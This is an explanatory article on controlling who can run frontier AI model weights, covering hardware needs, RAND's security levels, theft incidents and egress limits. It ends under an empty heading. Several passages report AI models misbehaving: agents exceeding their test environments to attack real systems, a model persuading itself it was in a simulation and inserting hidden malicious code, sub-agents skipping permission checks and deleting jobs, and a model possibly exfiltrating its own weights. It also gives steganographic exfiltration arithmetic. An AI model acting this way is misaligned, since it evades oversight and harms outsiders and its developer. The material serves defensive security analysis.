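# Controls on who can run copies of frontier AI models

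## What it takes to run a copy of a model

Controls on who can run copies of frontier AI models are the technical and legal means of deciding which people and organisations can run the most capable AI systems themselves. A trained model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough of the right chips can run it, and the file is easy to copy without removing the original. Developers and governments have tried or proposed several controls: guarding the file, slowing the rate at which data can leave the building that houses it, selling the model's answers instead of the file, making the file usable only on approved chips, tracking the chips, and using licences or export law. How much any of these can achieve depends on the size of the file and the price of the machines needed to run it.

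### Weights, architecture and inference

Software runs a language model by cutting the incoming text into short pieces called tokens, turning each token into a list of numbers, and multiplying those lists by very large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in the tables are the model's weights, and most of its parameters are weights, so people use the two words almost interchangeably. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time, over trillions of tokens of text, to improve the predictions. The architecture specifies the number of tables, their shapes, and the order in which the calculation uses them. The weights and architecture together are the working model. Running it to produce answers is called inference, which doesn't change the weights.

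Kimi K3, for example, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Most of the parameters are in blocks called experts, with 896 in each layer. For each token (a piece of text), the model uses only 16 of a layer's experts plus two shared ones, or about 104 billion parameters in total. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters available.

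The space each number takes is partly a choice. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Quantisation means storing each number in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest available value. This shrinks the file in proportion and usually makes the model's answers a little worse. To limit the loss of quality, Moonshot applied the rounding during the later stages of Kimi K3's training, so that the weights ended up at values that work at four bits.

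### One file, one server

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). An ordinary external hard drive can hold that.

Running the model requires loading its weights into the faster memory attached directly to the AI chips, because the calculation reads through billions of weights for every token. *NVIDIA HGX Solutions for AI & HPC featuring B200, H200, & H100*, from the hardware seller Exxact, lists a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, each with 192 gigabytes (GB) of this memory, for a total of 1,536 GB. The weights file takes up 1,000 GB, leaving 536 GB mainly for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

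Real machines have slightly less memory. The eight-chip B200 server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) has 1,440 GB, or 180 GB a chip, according to *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025). The trillion-parameter file still fits. AWS's servers with the newer B300 chip have 2.1 TB, according to *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025).

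| Model | Bits per weight | File | Room left on 8 B200s (1,440 GB) | Room left on 8 B300s (2,100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | does not fit | 100 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 440 GB | 1,100 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 940 GB | 1,600 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | mostly 4 | 1,560 GB | does not fit | 540 GB |

Kimi K3 is a 1.56 TB download, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026). At exactly four bits per weight it would be 1.4 TB, the figure that the rental marketplace Vast.ai gives in its *Kimi K3*. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, and the rest is probably parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. Vast.ai judges that a single server with eight B300s can run the model.

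One server can run a working copy of the model, which is enough for someone who wants it for a single project. A commercial service needs more because it has to answer many customers quickly. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, according to Yotta Labs.

Exxact's server with eight B200s had a configured price of $335,087.50 before shipping and tax. Renting is easier, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the eight-chip B200 server at $98.84 an hour and the B300 version at $112.32 in most US regions. These rates are due for revision in October 2026. The wider market was cheaper in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, or about $76 and $87 for eight. At $76 an hour, six months of continuous rent roughly equals Exxact's purchase price,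 and the renter pays no separate electricity bill.

### Training is another matter

Training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's model Grok 4 and used about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers seldom publish this number, but training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the leading models of late 2026 have very likely passed that figure.

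If a B200 sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, a reasonable round figure, a run of Grok 4's size needs 5×10¹¹ chip-seconds. The eight-chip server from the last calculation would take about 2,000 years to finish it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. Finishing within nine months would take about 21,000 chips and cost about $1.3 billion at November's rental price.

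Training the model takes about 21,000 chips, while running a copy takes eight. Copies are a concern because very few organisations can train a frontier model, but a huge number could afford to run one if they had the weights.

### Four things that people confuse

A library that downloaded Kimi K3 would hold the model's weights but couldn't run it without suitable computing hardware, which it could rent by the hour. Anyone who holds the weights can also alter the model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and much of that training resides in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the altered model at scale. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) likewise says that further training can cheaply unlock abilities that safety training had kept out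 of use.

Someone who obtains a model's weights gets the finished model without the training data, the code or the experience needed to build the next one, and must still supply chips and software that fits the architecture. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, overstates this access when it calls it "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". The think tank RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), makes the more careful claim that in some cases, though not all, the weights could let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

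Running a copy of a model requires the file containing its weights, as well as chips and software that can run it. Whoever runs the copy sees every question and answer and can hide them from the developer. A cloud company that rents out the chips might close the account, but the developer cannot shut the copy down directly.

Using a model that someone else runs is different from running a copy, even when the interface is the same. For example, people mostly use Ollama to run models on their own computers, and it offers Kimi K3 through the same command line. However, iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* points out that the inference happens on Ollama's servers and that the user needs a paid subscription. With this inference-only access, the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. Whoever runs the servers can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or cut the customer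 off.

Someone without a copy of a closed-weight model can instead run a substitute, a different model that does much of the same work. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that wanted that kind of work done had little reason to steal either closed model. K3 was a weaker substitute on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, where it scored 23.4 against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay before a substitute appears matters as much as its quality. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

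### Who might make a copy

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists three ways weights can end up outside a company's computers: somebody steals them, the model sends them out, or the company publishes them. Adding people who copy weights with permission, and separating insiders from outsiders, gives six possible copiers.

- The developer copies its own weights constantly, since each group of chips that serves customers needs a set.
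- A licensed host, usually a cloud company, receives the weights under contract and runs them on its own machines. The developer then depends on the host's security as well as its own.
- An insider is an employee or contractor who already has access. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort to protect weights against nation-states, noted in a talk that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).
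- An outside thief could be anyone from an amateur hacker to an intelligence service.
- After an open-weight release, any member of the public can make a copy, and can give copies to others.
- The model itself could do it, if it works as an agent with access to the systems that hold its weights. Thiergart wants developers to treat their models as a new type of insider threat for this reason. A model that got its file out would still need somebody's chips to run on, though as the prices above show, it would not need many.

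The evidence for some of these routes is much stronger than for others. Developers, hosts and downloaders make copies every day. Theft is harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because a competent thief would leave the original in place and say nothing, and a company that noticed the theft might prefer not to disclose it.

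### "Non-replicating in practice"

Every frontier model can be copied. Its developer copies it routinely, and the file has no physical property that would stop anyone else from doing so. A model can still be *non-replicating in practice*, meaning that only a few parties can run it during a stated period. A useful claim of this kind names the model, the number of parties that can run it, and the date until which this should hold. Without a date, the claim can hardly be tested, since someone can always answer a leak by saying that the protection worked until then.

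A developer's ability to choose who runs its model can end in a day, as it did with Kimi K3. Moonshot could limit the model to itself and any hosts it chose until 27 July 2026, when it published the full weights. From then on, anyone who had a suitable server or could afford to rent one could run the model.

The definition counts parties, and one party may run many copies. A developer running a hundred thousand copies satisfies the definition if none leak, but a single stolen copy on a rented server may break it. Chips limit how many copies anyone can run at once, but controlling them is a poor way to keep the number of parties to a handful. Buyers with enough money can get chips even where US law forbids the sale. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.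 That would deter a hobbyist but not a government or a large company, for which the weights are harder to get than the chips.

Size is less of a barrier to running smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, takes up roughly 10 GB at four bits per parameter and runs on a well-equipped Mac. Once the weights of a model like that are public, hardware requirements prevent almost no one from running it.

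### Three tests for any control

The first test of a control is whether it still matters after an open-weight release, either of the model itself or of a competitor's model that is about as good. Some controls would stop mattering immediately, while others, such as a limit on who can buy chips, may still slow people down.

Theft is a similar but harder case, because the developer has not agreed to it and may not know about it. The control has to either stop a thief from taking the model file or make the file useless to someone who can spend $87 an hour on a server and pay engineers to remove any protection in the software.

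Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, produces a substitute with its own weights and doesn't require copying the original's. A developer could therefore keep its weights secure, remain the only party able to run the model, and still lose much of its advantage to a rival that had access only as a customer.

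## Protecting stored weights from theft

Weight security means preventing the unauthorised removal, or exfiltration, of a model's weights in usable form from the machines where their owner keeps them. It has failed once an unauthorised person has a copy they can run, even if the company's other defences held.

Ordinary company security covers far more than model weights, including email, payroll, customer records, source code and laptops. A developer can protect all of these well and still lose its weights, because a researcher with a grudge and legitimate access could take them without breaking into anything. Poor security in these other areas also doesn't necessarily lead to the theft of weights.

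Developers limit misuse by training models to refuse some requests, filtering out dangerous questions, and closing abusive accounts. These safeguards would not stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a 186-page document from the company, describes two failures at Anthropic that did not involve stored weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including one called Mythos Preview, which they could access for roughly two weeks. The contractors never reached any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it could not have revoked a stolen copy of the weights that quickly. In the second failure, some 50,000 people who rated the models' answers for outside vendors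 could use the models without the filters that block questions about biological weapons, for eleven months up to that April.

Weight security also stops mattering once the owner publishes the weights. multipliercg points out in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that most of the known frontier models from China are open-weight and have no protection. Fairly few companies therefore have weights to protect.

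### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), introduced the scale that companies and journalists now use. The report focuses on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them can remember it after leaving the building. The weights take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the raw numbers to do their job.

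The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 6 national-security officials and 14 people who worked at frontier AI companies. From these interviews and the published literature, they listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways a thief could get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

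Fifteen of the 38 attack methods are conventional hacking, such as running unauthorised code, taking over legitimate accounts, breaking the login system, or bypassing it, for instance by finding a poorly protected second copy of the weights. Three come through suppliers. Three reach data or networks that are supposed to be inaccessible, for example through wiretaps or signals that leak from equipment. Seven are physical, ranging from a planted device to an armed break-in to a military takeover. Five work through people: bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure on the organisation, and access that the organisation approved. The remaining five are specific to AI and include distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights file.

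With the experts' help, the researchers scored each route for five classes of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (above 80%). No route scores more than 3 for amateurs. For a state's top-priority operation, 20 of the 38 routes score 5, including all five that work through people. Nine routes score 1 for all three non-state classes and higher for at least one of the two state classes, although Nevo and colleagues give the count as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.

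These scores are for a victim with the defences of an average tech company, so a serious AI developer ought to do better. "Success" means only that a step helped the thief make progress, and a complete theft may need several such steps. But each score covers a single operation, and thieves can try more than once. If one attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. The most capable states can each run more than 100 well-funded operations a year, though not all against the same company.

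### Five attackers, five levels

Nevo and colleagues define each security level (SL) by the attacker it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also does everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what the developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of the weights |
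| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Central storage, few authorised people, a narrow interface to the weights, an insider programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, specialised hardware at every external connection, vetting of investors |
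| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely disconnected network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware |

SL2 mostly requires developers to apply good security practices consistently. It already rules out keeping weights on laptops, which Thiergart found some developers still doing in 2025. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

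At SL3, protecting weights starts to differ from protecting other assets. The developer gathers all copies into a few closely watched systems and cuts the number of people with access. Everyone else works through a narrow interface. When a researcher asks to run the model or train it further, a small trusted program with access to the weights does this and returns the result. Sensitive operations need approval from several people. In its insider programme, the developer assumes that an employee will eventually betray it, or that a thief will steal an employee's login and be indistinguishable from that employee. It pays an outside team to simulate such an attack and test how far it can get. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and its advice for this level is mainly to reduce what can be attacked.

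At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the storage system, and confidential computing protects the weights even from the operator of the machine that runs them. The developer also occasionally tests its employees' integrity, vets its investors, and gives its security team the power to refuse product teams' requests for exceptions.

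SL5 requires stricter security than most companies would think reasonable. If the developer loses a key, nobody can recover it, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. If a critical system breaks, engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the fault.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer lets through half of the attacks that reach it, two layers let through a quarter of all attacks, four let through one in 16, and eight let through one in 256. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If a bribed administrator can switch off three of the eight layers at once, only five remain to stop an attack.

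The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less about the highest levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called that limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts also agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which contribute most to security. That makes it hard for a company with a limited budget to know where to start, and hard for anyone else to judge a company that has implemented two thirds of the measures.

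### Level 5 is still under construction

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A model that serves customers has to be reachable over the internet, and they saw no way to defend such a system with off-the-shelf products against a determined, capable state. They thought the missing defenses might take five years to develop and deploy, until about 2029, and that companies would probably need help from national-security agencies.

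The most important missing protection is a device that stores the weights and runs the model but has no way to export the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already use a similar device, the hardware security module, to store cryptographic keys. Building one for a frontier model is much harder because it has to contain all the hardware that runs the model, which is at least a server full of AI chips.

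Two groups have since taken up the work. multipliercg describes the SL5 Task Force as doing research and building prototypes to make SL5 a standard that AI companies could adopt. The Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure chip clusters. The developers' own security teams are working toward the same goal while trying not to slow their colleagues down, a constraint that may matter more than the engineering.

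### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that tie security measures to how dangerous a model is. Nevo and colleagues reviewed such policies in 2024 and found that none had yet defined concrete security plans. Anthropic has since become more specific. Its standard for its more capable models, ASL-3, is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop those attackers yet.

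*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on the company's weights. They include approval by two people before anyone gets access, a list of the only programs that may run, hardware security keys, limits on outgoing data, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Most of these belong to SL2 or SL3 on RAND's scale. Anthropic also wrote caveats about six of the ten controls, but redacted them and did not identify the six. The company has a decent reason, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell how good the controls are.

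*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of both companies. Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks, and that they could do much more and should be required to.

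Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating, since an outside reviewer can't see whether a control works, and Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report. But it doesn't help the company much overall, because Anthropic conceded the main point about states in its own August document. That document also lends some support to the "just below" rating. SL3 covers insiders up to and including a senior member of the research team, while Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so the company could fully meet its own standard and still fall short of SL3.

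The rating also fits Thiergart's 2025 guess that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. If both assessments are right, the leading companies have moved up by at most one level since then.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. It also quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider as saying that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, which is one of the few SL4 measures a company can meet just by spending money.

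Anthropic expects protecting stored weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Attackers gain from better AI models faster than defenses mature. The company's other protections also make theft more attractive, because stricter customer checks and barriers to distillation leave a rival who wants the model's abilities without its safeguards with fewer alternatives to stealing the weights.

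### Leaks, break-ins and a hidden recorder

Nevo and colleagues count one certain case, and perhaps a second, in which the weights of a model near the frontier of its day leaked permanently. They cite the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involve intruders and an alleged insider, but neither company is known to have lost a frontier model's weights in any of them.

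Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The break-in became public in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in the *New York Times* article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

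*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, published by CBS News in September 2026, is about three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India. The story is better evidence of how much effort initial access takes than of how secure the weights are.

A month later, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.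 If Anthropic's account is correct, this was a serious failure of company security but not of weight security, and it shows why companies keep their weights on a separate network from their business systems.

On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A recorder in a meeting room can capture plans and research ideas, which people can state in a sentence, but not a terabyte of weights. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, likewise concerned confidential documents rather than a model's weights.

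The incidents at the two companies don't show that the companies' defences around weights work, because none of the intruders appears to have been a state going after the weights with a state's resources. Some were researchers who wanted to publish what they had done. By contrast, RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national-security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of any known theft by a state is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

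### AI systems as attackers

RAND's scale ties attackers' skill to their money and people. An amateur with $1,000 can't do what ten professionals can do with $1 million, so a company can choose a security level by deciding which attackers it wants to stop. AI agents that hack well weaken this link because they let attackers with less money and fewer people carry out more skilled attacks.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in a September threat intelligence report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It based this on cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

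The clearest measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

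Those runs were easier than a real theft in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test also did not involve getting a terabyte file out of the building. Even so, RAND's amateur could pay for five such runs with a $1,000 budget. The two-year-old scores for what amateurs can do are probably too low, and a company that has reached SL2 because it fears only opportunists should review those scores.

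Models have also attacked real systems without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers during security tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm let them reach the internet. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The letter also quotes Anthropic's account of one incident, in which the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic started checking its records on 23 July, two days after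 OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

In OpenAI's case, models being tested attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open weights. The attack is more relevant to how far a model will go outside its test than to weight theft, because most of the weights there are free to download.

The UK institute also had an incident when it ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with several models that it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, one of which was an attempt to insert hidden malicious code into an open-source project.

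These attacks targeted outsiders, but for stored weights, a misbehaving agent is more worrying inside the developer, where agents now do much of the work with their users' permissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company found out through the deletion, since its monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

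The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still has gaps. One of its monitors checks a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. An insider-threat programme that checked so little of what human employees did would miss a great deal. But some of RAND's measures apply quite well to agents. Allowing access to the weights only through a narrow interface, and requiring two people's approval for anything further, restricts an agent in much the same way as it restricts a bribed engineer.

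### Can anyone keep a state out?

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomer" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* for people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but presents their case in its strongest form.

Iran took serious precautions at its Natanz enrichment plant, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an operation that reportedly cost about $1 billion. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government. An attacker needs only one route to work, and an AI company offers many because its hardware, code and data come from many suppliers and change constantly.

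The main drawback of tight security is that it slows research. Restricting access to the weights reduces the number of employees who can contribute, and splitting up information about the company's methods means fewer people spot mistakes. Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company that halved its research speed on its own would lose its place, and probably some of its researchers too. Requiring security clearances for everyone, the classic government solution, fails because so many of the essential people are not US citizens. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, as far as they can without falling too far behind, which isn't enough to stop a state from stealing the weights.

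At the extremes, some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority state operation. Both sides included people with relevant experience, and much of the evidence that could settle the question is classified.

Brundage concedes most of the objection, agreeing that a company probably can't keep its research ideas from a determined state, because a person can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to defend because they are huge, so limiting connection speeds can slow their theft, and because almost nobody needs to handle them directly, including most of the researchers who work on the model. It should therefore be possible to keep the weights inside a secure system that lets only questions in and answers out. The burden on each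 company could also fall if governments paid for some of the research and companies shared the designs, so that no company had to slow down alone.

Brundage argues that security sometimes works, citing nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used, and the private keys at the root of internet encryption. Billions of people depend on those keys every day, and their owners routinely keep them safe even though some would be worth billions to a thief.

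Comparing weights to root keys makes weights seem easier to protect than they are. A root key is tiny and can spend nearly all its time offline in a guarded room, while a popular model's weights are in use all day in the memory of thousands of chips, in many buildings, some of which belong to other companies. A better argument that weights can be protected is that they are large and few people need to read them. Pessimists don't have a good answer to this argument. Most of their examples are thefts of documents, which are small and which many people need to read, or sabotage, which doesn't require taking anything out of the building.

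Brundage also sets a more reachable goal than perfect security, which is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. The most expensive operation on RAND's scale has a budget of up to $1 billion. Renting the chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.3 billion at November's prices. So if a developer could force thieves to mount an operation at the top of RAND's scale for every theft, stealing would cost nearly as much as training.

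The real cost of a theft is lower. Nevo and colleagues point out that a state keeps its hackers, tools and stolen access from one operation to the next, so each additional target costs it much less than the first. A government that can't buy enough chips for a training run may also be willing to pay almost any price to steal a model's weights.

Brundage seems right that weights can be defended, and the doomers seem right that nobody is defending them well enough yet. Two companies are at about SL3, two levels short of what is needed to stop a top-priority state operation, and RAND expected the last level to take years to reach. Protection at that level is most likely to work first for a model that the developer hasn't released. Such a model has no customers who need to reach it over the internet, which removes the obstacle that RAND considered the hardest. It is also the model most worth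 stealing, since outsiders can't yet distil it. The developer would have to be willing to use its best model only from inside a closed network, and its own researchers would object to that.

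## Limiting how fast weights can leave

Even a model that serves customers over the internet sends out little data compared with the size of its weights. A 500-token answer takes up about 2 kilobytes, so a 1-terabyte weights file is as large as 500 million answers. A developer can use this difference by setting an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights.

Without a cap, a thief could send a model's weights over a 10-gigabit connection in 13 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing data at what its customers need, say 400 gigabytes a day, the theft takes at least two and a half days. Finishing that fast would use the whole allowance, so every customer would stop getting answers and somebody would be likely to notice.

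A careful thief would therefore hide the weights inside answers that still look normal, which is called steganography. A language model usually has several reasonable next words to choose from, and the choice can carry information to someone who knows what to look for. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that the speed of such a leak matters a great deal, because a very fast leak finishes before anyone can react, one that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to step in, and one that takes years may deliver an obsolete model. In their example of a fast leak, 10,000 servers each send a ten-thousandth of the weights, so a cap has to cover the combined traffic of all the servers.

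### How long a theft takes

The time needed to move the weights out is a simple division:

days = size of the weights in bits ÷ (tokens sent per day × hidden bits per token)

A 1-terabyte file contains 8×10¹² bits. If a service sends 10¹¹ tokens a day and a thief hides one bit of the file in each, the theft takes 80 days. At 0.02 hidden bits per token, 2×10⁹ bits leave each day, and the theft takes 4,000 days, or about 11 years.

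These inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. A service a hundred times as large would cut the 4,000 days to 40. But the calculation assumes that the thief receives every answer the service sends, and most answers go to other people. A thief whose accounts received 1% of the tokens would need a hundred times as long. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) shows that compressing the weights first reduces the amount of data a thief has to move.

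Brown and colleagues also include the risk that the thief is caught. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing is (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days the theft takes. At 1% a day, the thief has a 45% chance of getting through 80 days and practically no chance of getting through 4,000. In reality the chance of detection isn't fixed, but a longer theft gives the developer more opportunities to notice it.

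Even a theft that takes much less than 11 years can be pointless. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, a thief who wants a model for hacking and needs more than about 200 days to steal one might as well wait and download an open-weight substitute. In the example above, a limit of 0.4 hidden bits per token would make the theft take 200 days. Someone who wants this particular model, perhaps to study its weaknesses, might be willing to wait longer.

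### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced preliminary egress limits in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, as one of more than 100 new security controls. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes many of the others as established good practice but this one as more experimental. The security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed, even after seriously compromising Anthropic's systems. It did not give a figure for the cap, so outsiders can't use it in the formula. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which probably helped its security team as much as the cap itself did.

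In February 2026, Anthropic claimed more modestly that its limits on outgoing data made stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. By the end of August, it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. A default block restricts where data can go, but a cluster that serves customers also needs a cap on how much can leave, because the developer has to open at least one path for the model's answers.

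The limits also have to apply everywhere the weights are stored. Anthropic's main models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required these hosts to have equivalent security and named nine kinds of control, including audit logs and penetration tests. Bandwidth limits were not among the nine, though the list was not exhaustive.

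The same report raised the possibility of eventually keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company was sceptical in May 2026, after early discussions, that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running models on isolated systems in the near future.

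In the October update, Anthropic also announced a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. This method, called inference verification, aims to reduce the other number in the formula, the hidden bits per token.

### Checking an answer by computing it again

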